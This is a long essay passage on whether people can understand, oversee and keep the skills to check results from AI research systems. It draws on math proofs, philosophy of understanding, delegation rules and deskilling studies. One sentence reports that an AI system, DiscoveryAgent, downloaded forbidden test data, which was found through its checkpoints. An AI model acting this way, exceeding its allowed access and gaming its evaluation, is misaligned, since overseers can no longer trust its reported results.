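Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, correctly credits "human researchers" with reproducing the result, but they had help from AI. Pass used OpenAI's Codex extensively to study the proof and explore constructions, and wrote most of the text with it, though he says the main ideas were his own. Amanov and colleagues used language models to understand OpenAI's proofs and to find some of their generalisations. This is close to Krenn's hope that AI tools would help specialists break a machine's solution into parts.

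The new versions are clearer and shorter. The Lean proof of Pass's result is about 3,600 lines long, compared with about 20,700 for OpenAI's, although OpenAI's includes a lot of general-purpose code.

### Who will translate the rest?

Specialists in matrix multiplication, a famous problem, had good reason to drop other work. Most of the 372 problems in the October release will get less attention, so Xie (2026) tried in *What the Machine Invented* to make the manuscripts easier to approach. Some of them are nearly 200 pages long.

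Xie chose 38 prominent problems and had an AI system read the papers on each. The system usually picked out up to three "instruments", such as a lemma or construction that might be useful elsewhere, and traced what each one did in the proof. It then searched for earlier versions and judged whether each was new, a new combination of known ideas, a small refinement, or unclear. A later review compared the theorem statements and some arguments with the manuscripts and corrected mistakes in the first draft.

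Xie reports having already reused one lemma, from a paper on circuits with three layers of logic gates, to prove a limit on circuits with any fixed number of layers. The proof will appear separately.

The catalogue also gives some evidence on Carter's fear of alien concepts. AI systems repeatedly applied established methods where nobody seemed to have used them before. Xie found many new devices but no new theory on the scale of mathematicians' largest theories. So far, the volume of AI mathematics looks like a bigger obstacle than its strangeness. This evidence is weak, because an AI system that describes everything in familiar terms could make a strange idea look ordinary.

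### Illusions of understanding

A clear summary can also make readers think they understand more than they do. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in *Nature* in 2024 that AI tools encourage several such illusions. Scientists may mistake a tool's knowledge for their own. They may believe they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those the tool can handle. Or they may treat the tool as neutral, although its data and designers gave it a point of view.

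The first illusion is common without AI. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, then had them explain step by step how the devices work. People rated their understanding lower after trying. A fluent AI explanation could make the illusion worse, because the reader never has to try explaining the subject themselves.

We can answer the objection by testing the person without the tool. We can ask her to predict a case she has not seen, apply the idea to another problem, or correct a faulty version of it. A person who only feels that she understands should fail. Krenn and Champion propose a related test, modelled on Turing's, that judges an AI system by how well it teaches, but they concede that it cannot work on a large scale. Testing the learner is easier, though somebody still has to write good questions.

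Theseus does well on application, because the physicists carried an idea from qubits to systems with more states. But they had built the program and knew the field, so we do not know how much an outside physicist would learn from the same graph. Researchers could easily test this by showing outside physicists the four-detector graph and asking what happens with six detectors.

The grandmasters took something close to a real test of prediction, because they had to find moves in unfamiliar positions without AlphaZero's help. The researchers compared their scores before and after the lesson. But a player can choose the right move without being able to say when the concept would fail. A harder test would include positions where the concept seems to apply but leads to a bad move.

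There is strong evidence that researchers could apply the ideas from matrix multiplication. Li used one on a different calculation, and Amanov and colleagues extended the proof to other matrix shapes. It is less clear what the researchers who used AI along the way could have done without it.

Readers can test their understanding of Pass's telescoping sum by asking whether three multiplications would still leave a gap for the extra output if A had three coefficients instead of two. There would be no gap, because AP₁ would fill z⁰ to z² and z³AP₄ would start at z³, so we would need a fourth multiplication. Anyone who can work this out has understood that step, though not the whole proof.

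The evidence is thinnest on whether people can catch a mistake in what the machine taught them, which none of the three attempts set out to measure. This ability matters most to the doctor, who has to know when to reject a recommendation. Her team could give her two explanations of gene B's role, one with a planted flaw, and see whether she finds the flaw.

Even a perfect score would not remove Messeri and Crockett's other two illusions. A physicist might use graphs expertly yet never think of an experiment that a graph cannot represent. To notice the omission, she would need colleagues who work in some other way.

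### Theories with no short version

Some true results may be impossible to teach because they have no version short enough for a person to learn. We can prove that something like this happens in mathematics. For any limit on proof length that a computer can work out from the length of a statement, some theorems have no proof within the limit. Otherwise, a computer could decide whether a statement is provable by trying every proof up to the limit, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for every statement.

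This does not show how many interesting theorems are like that. A long proof can also have a short outline, as the proof of the four-colour theorem does. OpenAI's November proof that the matrix exponent is exactly 9/4 tests how much an outline can help us understand. The paper is 111 pages long and relies on companion manuscripts. Maier summarises the argument as a proof by contradiction. If an algorithm beat 9/4, people could use it repeatedly to compress networks that check whether all the words in a list are different, until the networks were smaller than another theorem allows.

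That summary explains the plan but not why the critical number is 9/4. Maier offers a geometric picture to explain the number, where the shared labels in matrix multiplication form a triangle and the critical arrangement is a tripod with three equal arms. A reader could repeat this without being able to use it. The proof may have no simpler version, or specialists may not have had time to find one. OpenAI's October argument also looked much harder before people had worked on it for a few weeks.

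Human height may be a clearer example. Loïc Yengo and colleagues (2022) linked more than 12,000 genetic variants to height, most with tiny effects. "Many genes each matter a little" is a true summary and helps explain why heights vary so smoothly, but we can't use it to predict how tall a particular child will be. For that we need the long list of variants, which no person could hold in mind. Krenn's plan to divide a solution into manageable parts would not help much here, because each part is already easy to understand and the difficulty is in adding up thousands of them.

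In *More-than-human science*, the philosopher Brandon Boesch considers a future in which AI systems pursue questions that interest no human scientist and learn things our brains cannot grasp. According to Carter, Boesch believes human curiosity would survive this, and people would carry on a parallel science of their own because they need to understand and explain.

Such a science would probably favour questions whose answers people can follow, and it would have to accept rougher predictions. Carter sees the same curiosity as a reason to build the translation layer, so that the two sciences stay in contact. A human geneticist might then study why so many genes affect height, while a doctor checking whether a child was growing normally would consult the machine's list.

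## Whether someone must understand what the layers produce

A doctor can use a list of 12,000 genetic variants associated with height, even though no person could hold the whole list in mind. If that is acceptable, perhaps nobody needs to understand what a research stack produces, as long as the results work and some part of the stack can use them.

### Could another layer do the understanding?

The physicist Iulia Georgescu, who was once close to evangelising for AI in research, now argues in *Science Needs Scientists* that discovering something is different from understanding it. In 1953, for example, Enrico Fermi, John Pasta, Stanislaw Ulam and Mary Tsingou used an early computer at Los Alamos to simulate a chain of masses joined by springs whose pull was not quite proportional to their stretch. They expected the energy to spread evenly along the chain, but it spread out, came back and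 spread out again. The research this surprise prompted on such systems continued into the 1970s.

Georgescu sorts instruments by how they extend human abilities. A telescope strengthens a sense we already have, other devices turn sound into a picture, and a radiation detector registers something we cannot sense at all. AI tools add what she calls integration, the ability to combine hundreds of very different sources. The more sources they combine, the harder it is for a scientist to trace how the evidence led to the conclusion.

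She also relies on de Regt's account, in which a theory is intelligible to scientists who have the skills to use it fruitfully. On this view, machines may make discoveries and even generate explanations, but people still have to learn to work with a theory before it becomes intelligible.

Readers of the Cosmos Institute blog, which published the essay, asked why the user has to be human. Their argument goes like this:

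1. A theory is intelligible if someone or something can use it fruitfully.
2. A further layer of AI tools can use the theory fruitfully.
3. So the theory is intelligible, even if no human grasps it.

"Intelligible" always means intelligible *to* someone. A letter in Finnish is readable to Finns, but a person who knows no Finnish can't read it, even if she employs people who can. De Regt's account likewise ties intelligibility to the skills of particular users, so if AI tools can use the theory, that shows only that it is intelligible to them. To conclude that it is also intelligible to us, we would have to assume that people understand whatever their tools can use. That assumption is false, since a child can use a calculator without understanding the arithmetic it performs.

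Philosophers also disagree about whether AI tools can use a theory in the way that understanding requires. Barman and colleagues (2024) treat understanding as an ability and would measure it by behaviour. On their account, a system understands a phenomenon to the degree that it represents it fully enough, explains it in a way that fits the evidence, and correctly works out what would happen if things were different. Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, replies that ability is too low a standard. Most people can see what is in front of them, but a radiologist had to learn to see tumours in an X-ray and deserves credit for it. Stuart thinks practical understanding requires skills of this kind, for which the agent is responsible, and, like most philosophers of AI, denies that current systems can be responsible for anything.

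Stuart's example is AlphaFold, which does not understand what a protein is. It is harder to say the same of an agent that designs a protein, reads the result of a binding test and revises the design. Knowing whether a system deserves credit also does little to help a scientist predict what it will get right. Even if we grant that the tools use the theory well and understand it, the argument does not show that we understand it too.

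One objection to requiring human understanding is that if AI systems were members of the scientific community, a theory they could use would be intelligible to science. Heidari and Mohseni don't rule out such membership, since communities decide who belongs and have changed their minds before. But they hold that science aims at *human* understanding because it serves human ends. If a society acts on theories that only its machines understand, it can't contest those theories or tell when they are wrong.

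Heidari and Mohseni include "human" in their definition of the aim. A critic could object that this settles the question by definition, but their reason for including it is stronger than the definition. Suppose agents use a theory about gene B to design ten good drugs, and a patient taking one of them becomes pregnant. Her doctor has to decide whether to stop the drug, and the patient will live with the consequences. The doctor can ask the agents, and if they use the theory well, their advice will usually be good. Relying on them would then be much like relying on a cardiologist.

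### Relying on what others know

That comparison is the basis of a second argument:

1. Scientists may reasonably rely on colleagues and instruments that they do not understand.
2. AI layers are more of the same.
3. So relying on AI layers is nothing new.

The philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that a person can rationally believe a claim without being able to gather, judge or even follow the evidence for it, if they have good reasons to think someone else has done the necessary inquiry. For someone outside a field, thinking for oneself is often less rational than relying on an expert.

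Experts are in this position too. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. Making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups examined more than two million pictures to find 47 events involving charmed particles. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. The experimenters could not have revised the theory, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

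Hardwig reduces such cases to a chain:

- A knows that m.
- B knows that n.
- C relies on A for m, and knows that if m is true, so is o.
- D relies on B for n and on C for o, and knows that if both are true, so is p.
- E relies on D for p.

Nobody in the chain has all the evidence for the claim. Hardwig says that we must either accept that people can know things "vicariously" or say that only the community as a whole knows the claim.

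The kidney stack has this shape, with agents as A to D and the doctor as E. But Hardwig adds that a chain of appeals to authority is sound only if it ends with someone who has the necessary evidence. If A is an AI system, it is unclear who that would be.

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that there may be nobody who understands what an AI system used in science does. In the usual view, scientists may rely on an instrument they don't understand if somebody else understands it, takes responsibility for it and deserves their trust. Trust here means more than expecting something to work, because it can be betrayed, and a machine can only disappoint us. But when an AI system is too complex for anyone to follow, nobody can take informed responsibility for what it does. In one of Koskinen's examples, researchers designed a small printed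 patch that made image classifiers see a toaster in almost any scene. The attack worked, but it was not entirely clear why.

Boge and Paul Grünke call such a process fundamentally opaque, meaning that nobody can know every element that matters, whereas Humphreys's essential opacity is relative to a particular person.

Ortmann (2025), in *Of opaque oracles*, argues that biologists are right to rely on AlphaFold 2 even though nobody understands everything it learned. On this view, their reliance is justified because experiments have established how reliable it is for a given use, and trustworthy researchers did the evaluation. Zakharova goes further, arguing that AlphaFold's predictions count as scientific knowledge, despite their opacity, because of the role they play in collective science.

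Ortmann seems right about AlphaFold. The chain ends with people who have evidence of the program's record, though not of how it works. Requiring full understanding would also be too strict in general, since a dog's owner can be fully responsible for the dog without knowing how its brain works.

But a track record has to come from many similar cases with known answers. Scientists could compare AlphaFold's predictions with many structures found by experiment. An AI scientist's account of why kidneys scar is nearly one of a kind, and the nearest figure we have, 58% accuracy for Kosmos's synthesis statements, is not reassuring. So the second argument is strongest for the bottom layer and weakest for the top. Heidari and Mohseni would add that even at the bottom, reliability gives us knowledge but not understanding.

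### When no living person understands

Heidari and Mohseni respond to the claim that this is nothing new mainly by arguing that scientists who lost know-how in the past could still question the people who had it, whereas AI can take over both the work and the criticism of it. This account oversimplifies the past.

During the Cold War, American workers made a secret material, code-named Fogbank, for nuclear warheads. Production stopped in 1989. When the government needed more about a decade later, few records existed and most of the workers had gone. Engineers rebuilt the process and still had trouble with the product. They eventually found that the original raw material had contained an impurity that the product needed and that modern processing removed. The original workers had never known that the impurity mattered, so even when production was going well, no expert could have explained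 its role.

Old software has had similar problems. In April 2020, as unemployment claims soared, the governor of New Jersey asked for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959, because the state's benefits system still ran on it. In many such systems, the people who knew why a rule was there have retired or died.

AI would not be the first technology to leave people using things that nobody understands, but these cases show that this can cause problems. Fogbank delayed work on the warheads, and the state was short of people who could change its benefits system when it needed the system most.

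In both cases people could also recover what they had lost. Someone who learns COBOL can read the benefits program line by line, and chemists could analyse the old material. Nobody can yet read a language model's billions of numbers like this, but the results an AI system produces may be much easier to read than the system itself. Specialists analysed OpenAI's October proof on matrix multiplication in detail within weeks, because the whole argument was on the page. AI could even help people recover the older knowledge. A commenter on the philosopher Eric Schliesser's blog, discussing the "insanely arcane" databases of the US Social Security system, expected language models to make government systems much easier to follow.

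Heidari and Mohseni's point about criticism holds up better in this comparison. When an old benefits program made a mistake, the claimant noticed the wrong payment and a clerk could look into it. Both were outside the program, and neither needed to understand it. In a research stack, other agents may be the first to examine a doubtful result, and for a while the only ones. The scale also differs. Fogbank was one material in one factory, whereas a field that handed all its analysis to agents could lose many techniques at once and have few people left who knew related ones.

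### Do scientists still control the method?

Humphreys thought that machine learning could push people out of the centre of science. Ratti (2026) reconstructs the argument in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. People choose a neural network's general design, but the network builds its own internal representation of the data. In a traditional scientific model, most parts stand for something, such as a temperature or a reaction rate. In a neural network, one feature may be spread over many nodes, and each node may help represent many features. If nobody can translate the network's representation into the terms of a scientific field, people lose control of how the field reaches its results.

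Ratti defines control by two conditions he adapts from a debate about autonomous weapons. *Tracking* requires that a method respond to the standards scientists accept. *Tracing* requires that at least one scientist can follow how the method reached its result. Both conditions come in degrees. Biologists who copy DNA in the laboratory, for example, can compare each step with current standards and explain how the final product came about. But a network that recognises cancer from an irrelevant mark on the scans fails the tracking condition, and scientists may miss the failure because the network is accurate on those scans.

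Ratti thinks Humphreys was too pessimistic, partly because opacity matters for some purposes and not for others. A cancer biologist who wants to explain how a tumour develops needs to know which genes and proteins do what, and she can't get that from a model with thousands of features. If she wants to sort tumours into types, she can compare the model's groups with clinical and laboratory measurements without looking inside the model.

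Scientists also make many of the decisions around the network. They frame the problem, choose the data and decide what counts as a good result. Suppose that a model flags samples as cancerous. Its precision P is the share of flagged samples that really are cancer, and its recall R is the share of real cancers that it flags. A common score combines them as

F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R),

where a larger β gives more weight to recall. Take one model with P = 0.9 and R = 0.6, and another with P = 0.6 and R = 0.9. With β = 1, both score 0.72. With β = 2, the first scores 0.64 and the second 0.82. A doctor who thinks a missed cancer is much worse than a false alarm would set β to 2 and choose the second model, without knowing how either works.

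This is real control, but in a research stack the agents may make these decisions too. In the kidney example, the data agent decided which cells to discard, and it could just as easily have chosen β. Ratti's reply is a much better defense of a scientist who builds and tests her own model than of a doctor who receives a recommendation.

Ratti also concedes that tools can influence the questions biologists ask, as well as the other way round. Biologists have traditionally wanted to know the mechanisms of disease. If their best tools are good at prediction and poor at explanation, they may drift towards questions that only require prediction. Jeannot similarly worries that science as a whole could become better at solving problems but stop explaining to people why the world is as it is. This could happen without anyone deciding on it, through thousands of sensible choices about which project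 is likely to work.

### Remedies that hide things of their own

Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, argues that institutions set up to deal with opacity create more of it, and finds this pattern in Rousseau's 1755 writing on government. A ruler, unlike the manager of an estate, cannot see what everyone is doing, so the ruler appoints officials, but then cannot see what all of them are doing. Inspectors can watch the officials, and a census can make the population easier to see, but both need staff and methods that the ruler cannot follow either.

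Schliesser expects the same with AI. We could build machines to check AI systems, but people would have to maintain, diagnose and repair those machines, which would be opaque too. He concludes that real expertise will become more valuable. The mathematician Terence Tao has compared an AI proof to a helicopter ride that skips the journey on which mathematicians learn the landscape. If fewer people know the landscape, it becomes harder and more expensive to find someone who can check the next answer. (A reader objected that one can at least watch where a helicopter goes, and that a teleporter would be a better comparison. Schliesser agreed.)

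In a later post, *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser adds that AI may make it harder to learn from disasters. After a plane crash, investigators use the flight recorder and the wreckage to work out what happened. He says that language models have no equivalent, so investigators may learn that a model's output contributed to a failure without learning what in the model caused it. DiscoveryAgent's checkpoints partly address this problem. They helped researchers find out that the system had downloaded forbidden test data, but they do not record why the underlying model did so.

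Schliesser is right that remedies bring opacity of their own, but they can still be worth having. A king may not understand how his census office works, yet he knows far more about the population with it than without it. Some remedies also do not need a further layer of machines to watch them. Lean's kernel, for example, is small enough for experts to read and for others to rewrite independently. A further layer is hardest to avoid when the check is itself a judgement, such as whether a hypothesis is promising.

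### A test for delegation

If people cannot understand everything, they need a way to decide what to delegate. Heidari and Mohseni propose a two-part test. The first part, on human understanding, allows scientists to delegate a task only when their community can still make sense of the results, defend them and challenge them on its own, and will keep the skills to do so. The second part, on human direction, requires accountable people to judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human purposes. Researchers answer for the scientific process, while the institutions and communities that the research affects set its goals.

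The requirement falls on the community, so the doctor does not have to understand everything herself. This is Hardwig's chain with the condition that people, not only machines, hold the understanding at its various points. Applied to the kidney stack, the test gives roughly these answers:

| Task | Can agents do it? |
|---|---|
| Choosing kidney scarring as the problem | They can suggest it, but people decide |
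| Finding and screening 600 papers | Yes, if researchers understand the studies their claims rest on |
| Choosing the statistical method | They can propose one, but researchers must be able to judge whether it fits |
| Repeating an analysis to see if it holds | Yes, if researchers understand the work being repeated |
| Deciding what a 40% fall in scar protein means | They can offer readings, but a named author answers for the conclusion |

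Heidari and Mohseni assume throughout that AI is better than people at these tasks. They still want people to choose the questions, and they compare this choice to an election. Even if an AI system could predict the winner with certainty, announcing the prediction would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting.

Much of this would be impossible to enforce, because nobody can see whether a researcher chose a hypothesis or accepted the one an AI system ranked first. So Heidari and Mohseni ask for things that others can check. A named person has to answer for each question and conclusion, give reasons for it, and have real authority to reject what the AI proposes. Colleagues can then test whether that person can defend the work without AI, as they already do in talks and in replies to reviewers.

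Heidari says that Claude suggested the original wording of the two-part test and that she adopted it with minor changes. By the standard she and Mohseni propose, this is fine if they can explain and defend the test themselves.

The test's weak point is the word "can", since a community may believe it can still contest a kind of result when nobody has tried for years. New Jersey presumably thought it could change its benefits system. The test would be more reliable if fields sometimes had people try to contest such results and recorded how they did.

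### Rules for findings that nobody can explain yet

Agents may verify results faster than people can understand them. Heidari and Mohseni would let people use such results, under four rules:

- Labelling: authors who report a result found by AI say whether any human can explain why it holds.
- Dependence: authors whose argument relies on a result that nobody understands say so.
- Building understanding: funders pay for the work of explaining verified results, and institutions give credit for it.
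- Priority: this work starts with results whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, results that many others depend on, and results that bear on human direction.

A label for results that an author claims to understand is easier to check than a statement about how someone used AI, because anyone can ask the author to explain the result.

The dependence rule is the least obvious of the four in practice. Suppose a stack produces three findings, each relying on the one before:

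1. Switching off gene B lowers scar protein in cultured kidney cells. Several laboratories have confirmed this, but nobody can explain it.
2. Patients with an overactive gene B are likely to scar faster. This follows from finding 1 and a survey of gene activity in patients.
3. Clinics should test for an overactive gene B and see those patients more often. This follows from finding 2 and the cost of the visits.

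The paper reporting finding 2 has to declare that it relies on something nobody understands. But the paper reporting finding 3 cites only finding 2, and anyone can explain how finding 2 follows from its premises. If researchers therefore treat finding 2 as understood, the paper reporting finding 3 has nothing to declare. Clinic staff who read that paper will then see no sign that it depends on something nobody understands, just as the doctor never saw AlphaFold's low confidence score.

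Heidari and Mohseni want the rule to stop unexplained findings from "looking understood" as they spread, so it has to track, for any finding F, the set U(F) of unexplained findings that F relies on, directly or indirectly. To build the set, we take each finding G that F uses, add everything in U(G), and add G itself if nobody can explain it. Here U(2) and U(3) both contain finding 1. Lean's command for listing a theorem's axioms already works this way, since it includes the axioms of every lemma the theorem uses.

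A list is much more useful than a simple warning. Suppose each finding relies on three others in the layer below, and people cannot explain 10% of findings. A finding in the third layer then has 3 + 9 = 12 others beneath it. If the gaps are independent, the chance that at least one of the 12 is unexplained is 1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%. Most papers would carry the warning, and readers would soon ignore it. A list shows readers which finding is the problem. Researchers can also count how many lists contain finding 1, which is the number they need for the priority rule.

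If biologists later explain finding 1, it drops off every list. If they discover instead that it holds only in cells from young donors, they can trace everything that relied on it.

Relying on a finding is different from getting an idea from it. If doctors ran a trial and found that the extra visits helped patients with an overactive gene B, the trial would support finding 3 directly. Finding 1 would have inspired the trial, but the result would stand even if finding 1 were wrong. Authors would have to make this distinction themselves. Heidari and Mohseni note that software could check whether a disclosure is complete, but not whether it is accurate.

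### Urgent need and the cost of waiting

These rules cover results that people use before they understand them. Heidari and Mohseni make a separate exception for urgent cases, where scientists might hand even the investigation and interpretation to AI because a faster result would save many lives. They set four conditions: the stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their legitimate representatives must decide democratically to suspend the requirement of understanding, the suspension must be public, and the results must have priority for later explanation. People must still choose the goals and take responsibility for them.

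A democratic decision could take longer than the emergency allows. Governments could avoid this delay by agreeing in advance on what counts as an emergency and who may declare one, as many already do for epidemics.

The strongest objection to requiring that someone understand the results is that it would delay their benefits. Suppose a new kidney drug would save 1,000 lives a year. If doctors had to wait two years for biologists to explain it, 2,000 people would die whom the drug could have saved.

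Heidari and Mohseni answer that doctors would not have to wait, because their framework covers only what scientists may record as understood and leaves people free to use a drug that has passed its trials. They add that using what nobody understands makes people less able to foresee and correct the harm it does. In the extreme, they say, human survival requires that people can rebuild or replace the systems they depend on.

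The first answer handles existing drugs well, but undiscovered ones less well. If agents proposed 1,000 candidate treatments a year and experts could seriously assess only 100, the other 900 would have to wait, or someone would have to approve them without assessing them. The urgent-need exception would not remove this limit, because it keeps people in charge of direction. Heidari and Mohseni do allow people to delegate routine choices if they keep control of the standards. A committee could let agents test any candidate on cultured cells and save its time for deciding which ones to try in patients. That would shorten the queue, but some good drugs would still arrive late.

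They also admit that money and time spent explaining results that already work cannot go to finding new ones. They think the explanations are still worth it because understanding is valuable in itself, helps people correct mistakes and lets a society govern its own affairs. A patient with failing kidneys may not care much about understanding for its own sake or about how society governs itself. She has more reason to care about correcting mistakes, because if her drug starts to harm her, somebody will have to work out why.

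## Whether people keep the skills to look inside

To work out why a drug harms a patient, someone must be able to retrace the analysis behind the drug. Suppose a bioinformatician on the doctor's team finds that the data agent threw out 12,000 of the 100,000 cells in each kidney sample. She suspects this is too many, because she has cleaned such data herself and once discarded cells that looked damaged but were actually diseased. A successor who had only read the agent's reports would have no experience to judge that number by.

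The worry behind this example has three steps:

1. People can judge a layer's work only if they could do that work themselves, at least roughly.
2. They gain and keep this ability through practice.
3. The layer does the work they would have practised on.

If all three steps hold, a layer that works well gradually reduces the number of people who could tell when it goes wrong. The first step is false for answers that are much easier to check than to find, such as formal proofs, but it is plausible where checking requires judgement, as with the discarded cells.

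### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that operators of computer-run industrial plants can lose the skills they need when the automation fails. Designers automated whatever they could and left operators to watch the system and take over when it failed. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate. After years of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Taking over also requires more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong.

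People also find it hard to recall knowledge they rarely use, and classroom teaching without practical exercises does little to help. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Research stacks are in the same position today, since most people who supervise agents learned their field by doing the work. How well they supervise is therefore weak evidence of how well their successors will.

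Even highly motivated people cannot pay close attention to a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. It also makes little sense to have a person check a computer's decisions if the plant uses the computer because human judgement is not good enough.

Some of this applies less to science. A plant operator may have seconds to react, but a scientist who doubts a finding can usually spend a month on it and relearn a forgotten method, provided there is still someone, or at least a good textbook, to learn it from.

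Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly during each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. A simulator cannot include faults that nobody has thought of, so the training should also teach general strategies for solving unfamiliar problems. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get so little practice. A laboratory could likewise have its staff analyse one dataset in twenty by hand, but this would look more wasteful as its agents improved.

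### An hour with an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI help stops people from acquiring a skill. They recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. All 52 then took a quiz without AI.

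The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The difference was 0.738 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random person from the group without AI would outscore a random person from the AI group about 70% of the time. The AI group finished slightly faster on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

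The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a supervisor of AI-written code needs most. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because it ran into more errors and had to fix them. The median participant in that group encountered three errors, compared with one in the AI group.

People used the assistant in quite different ways, and their scores varied accordingly:

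| How they used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

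These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach. Perhaps the more curious programmers asked for explanations and would have done well anyway.

The experiment also covered only an hour of learning, and the participants were paid a flat fee to use a library they did not need for their jobs. It shows that people who finish a task with AI can learn less from it, but not that anyone lost a skill they already had. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that do the whole task to have a larger effect than the chat assistant they tested.

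### Experienced doctors with the AI switched off

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined whether doctors lost a skill they already had. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and then had it on for some days and off for others.

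The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before AI was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 doctors did them all, and each had already done more than 2,000. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

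This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The association remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything. The centres also became busier, with the total number of colonoscopies rising from 795 to 1,382, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and this freed them to take more patients from the waiting list.

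The doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients even with the AI switched on, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of AI because the doctors in them had become worse at working without it. But the workload or the mix of patients may have lowered detection both with and without the AI.

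A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling in only this one study. A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the share of patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

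| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers accounted for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after having AI than before. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

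Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss may be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors may have become less attentive without forgetting how to recognise an adenoma, which would be much easier to correct. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* finds a "reassuring signal" in a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline over three years. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors can improve or decline for other reasons over such a long period.

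We can't infer much from either result about fully automated analysis, because a doctor who uses this AI still steers the camera and looks at the bowel, and so keeps practising most of the skill. If agents clean the data, choose the test and write up the result, a scientist may not practise any of the skills of analysis.

### Players and students who improved

Chess is the best-known case where training with computers seems to have improved people's skills. Leading players have trained with programs for decades, and the best of them are widely thought to be stronger than any earlier generation. Chess ratings are weak evidence for this, because they only compare players with their contemporaries. The board game Go has better data. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021, and found that the players' decisions improved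 markedly after superhuman programs appeared.

The rules of competition probably explain much of this. Players may not use a program during a serious game, so what they learn from one in training is useful only if they can remember and apply it alone. Scientists, by contrast, mostly get credit for the finished paper, and agents can help with all of it.

Trials with students are more mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several of them. In one, by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant raised 211 participants' scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Participants who had the assistant explain concepts gained most, while those who had it generate text lost their gains when they no longer had access to it. Fan and colleagues found that ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference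 to what 117 participants learned. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, people did better with AI and then worse without it, mainly if they had asked for solutions rather than hints.

In most of these comparisons, as in Shen and Tamkin's, the participants chose what to ask. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by varying the tool. They gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey an ordinary chatbot, a version designed to give hints without the answer, or no AI during mathematics practice. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI, while those who had used the hint version did about as well.

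Whether learners still have to do some of the reasoning seems to matter more than whether they always attempt a task before asking for help. The two programmers with the highest average quiz score had the AI write the code first and then questioned it. Trying first is probably still good advice, and the grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero's puzzles did so.

Outside such trials, people may not choose to do so. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer cohorts practise in a different style from earlier ones. The difference is consistent with AI use, but the data do not establish that AI caused it.

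Research stacks currently resemble the ordinary chatbot, because agents hand over finished analyses. Builders could add a training mode that shows students the raw data and withholds the agent's analysis until they have submitted their own. The agent could then point out where the two differ and ask the student to explain why. This would take longer than reading a finished analysis, so a laboratory would need a reason to pay for the extra time.

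### Who will pay to train scientists?

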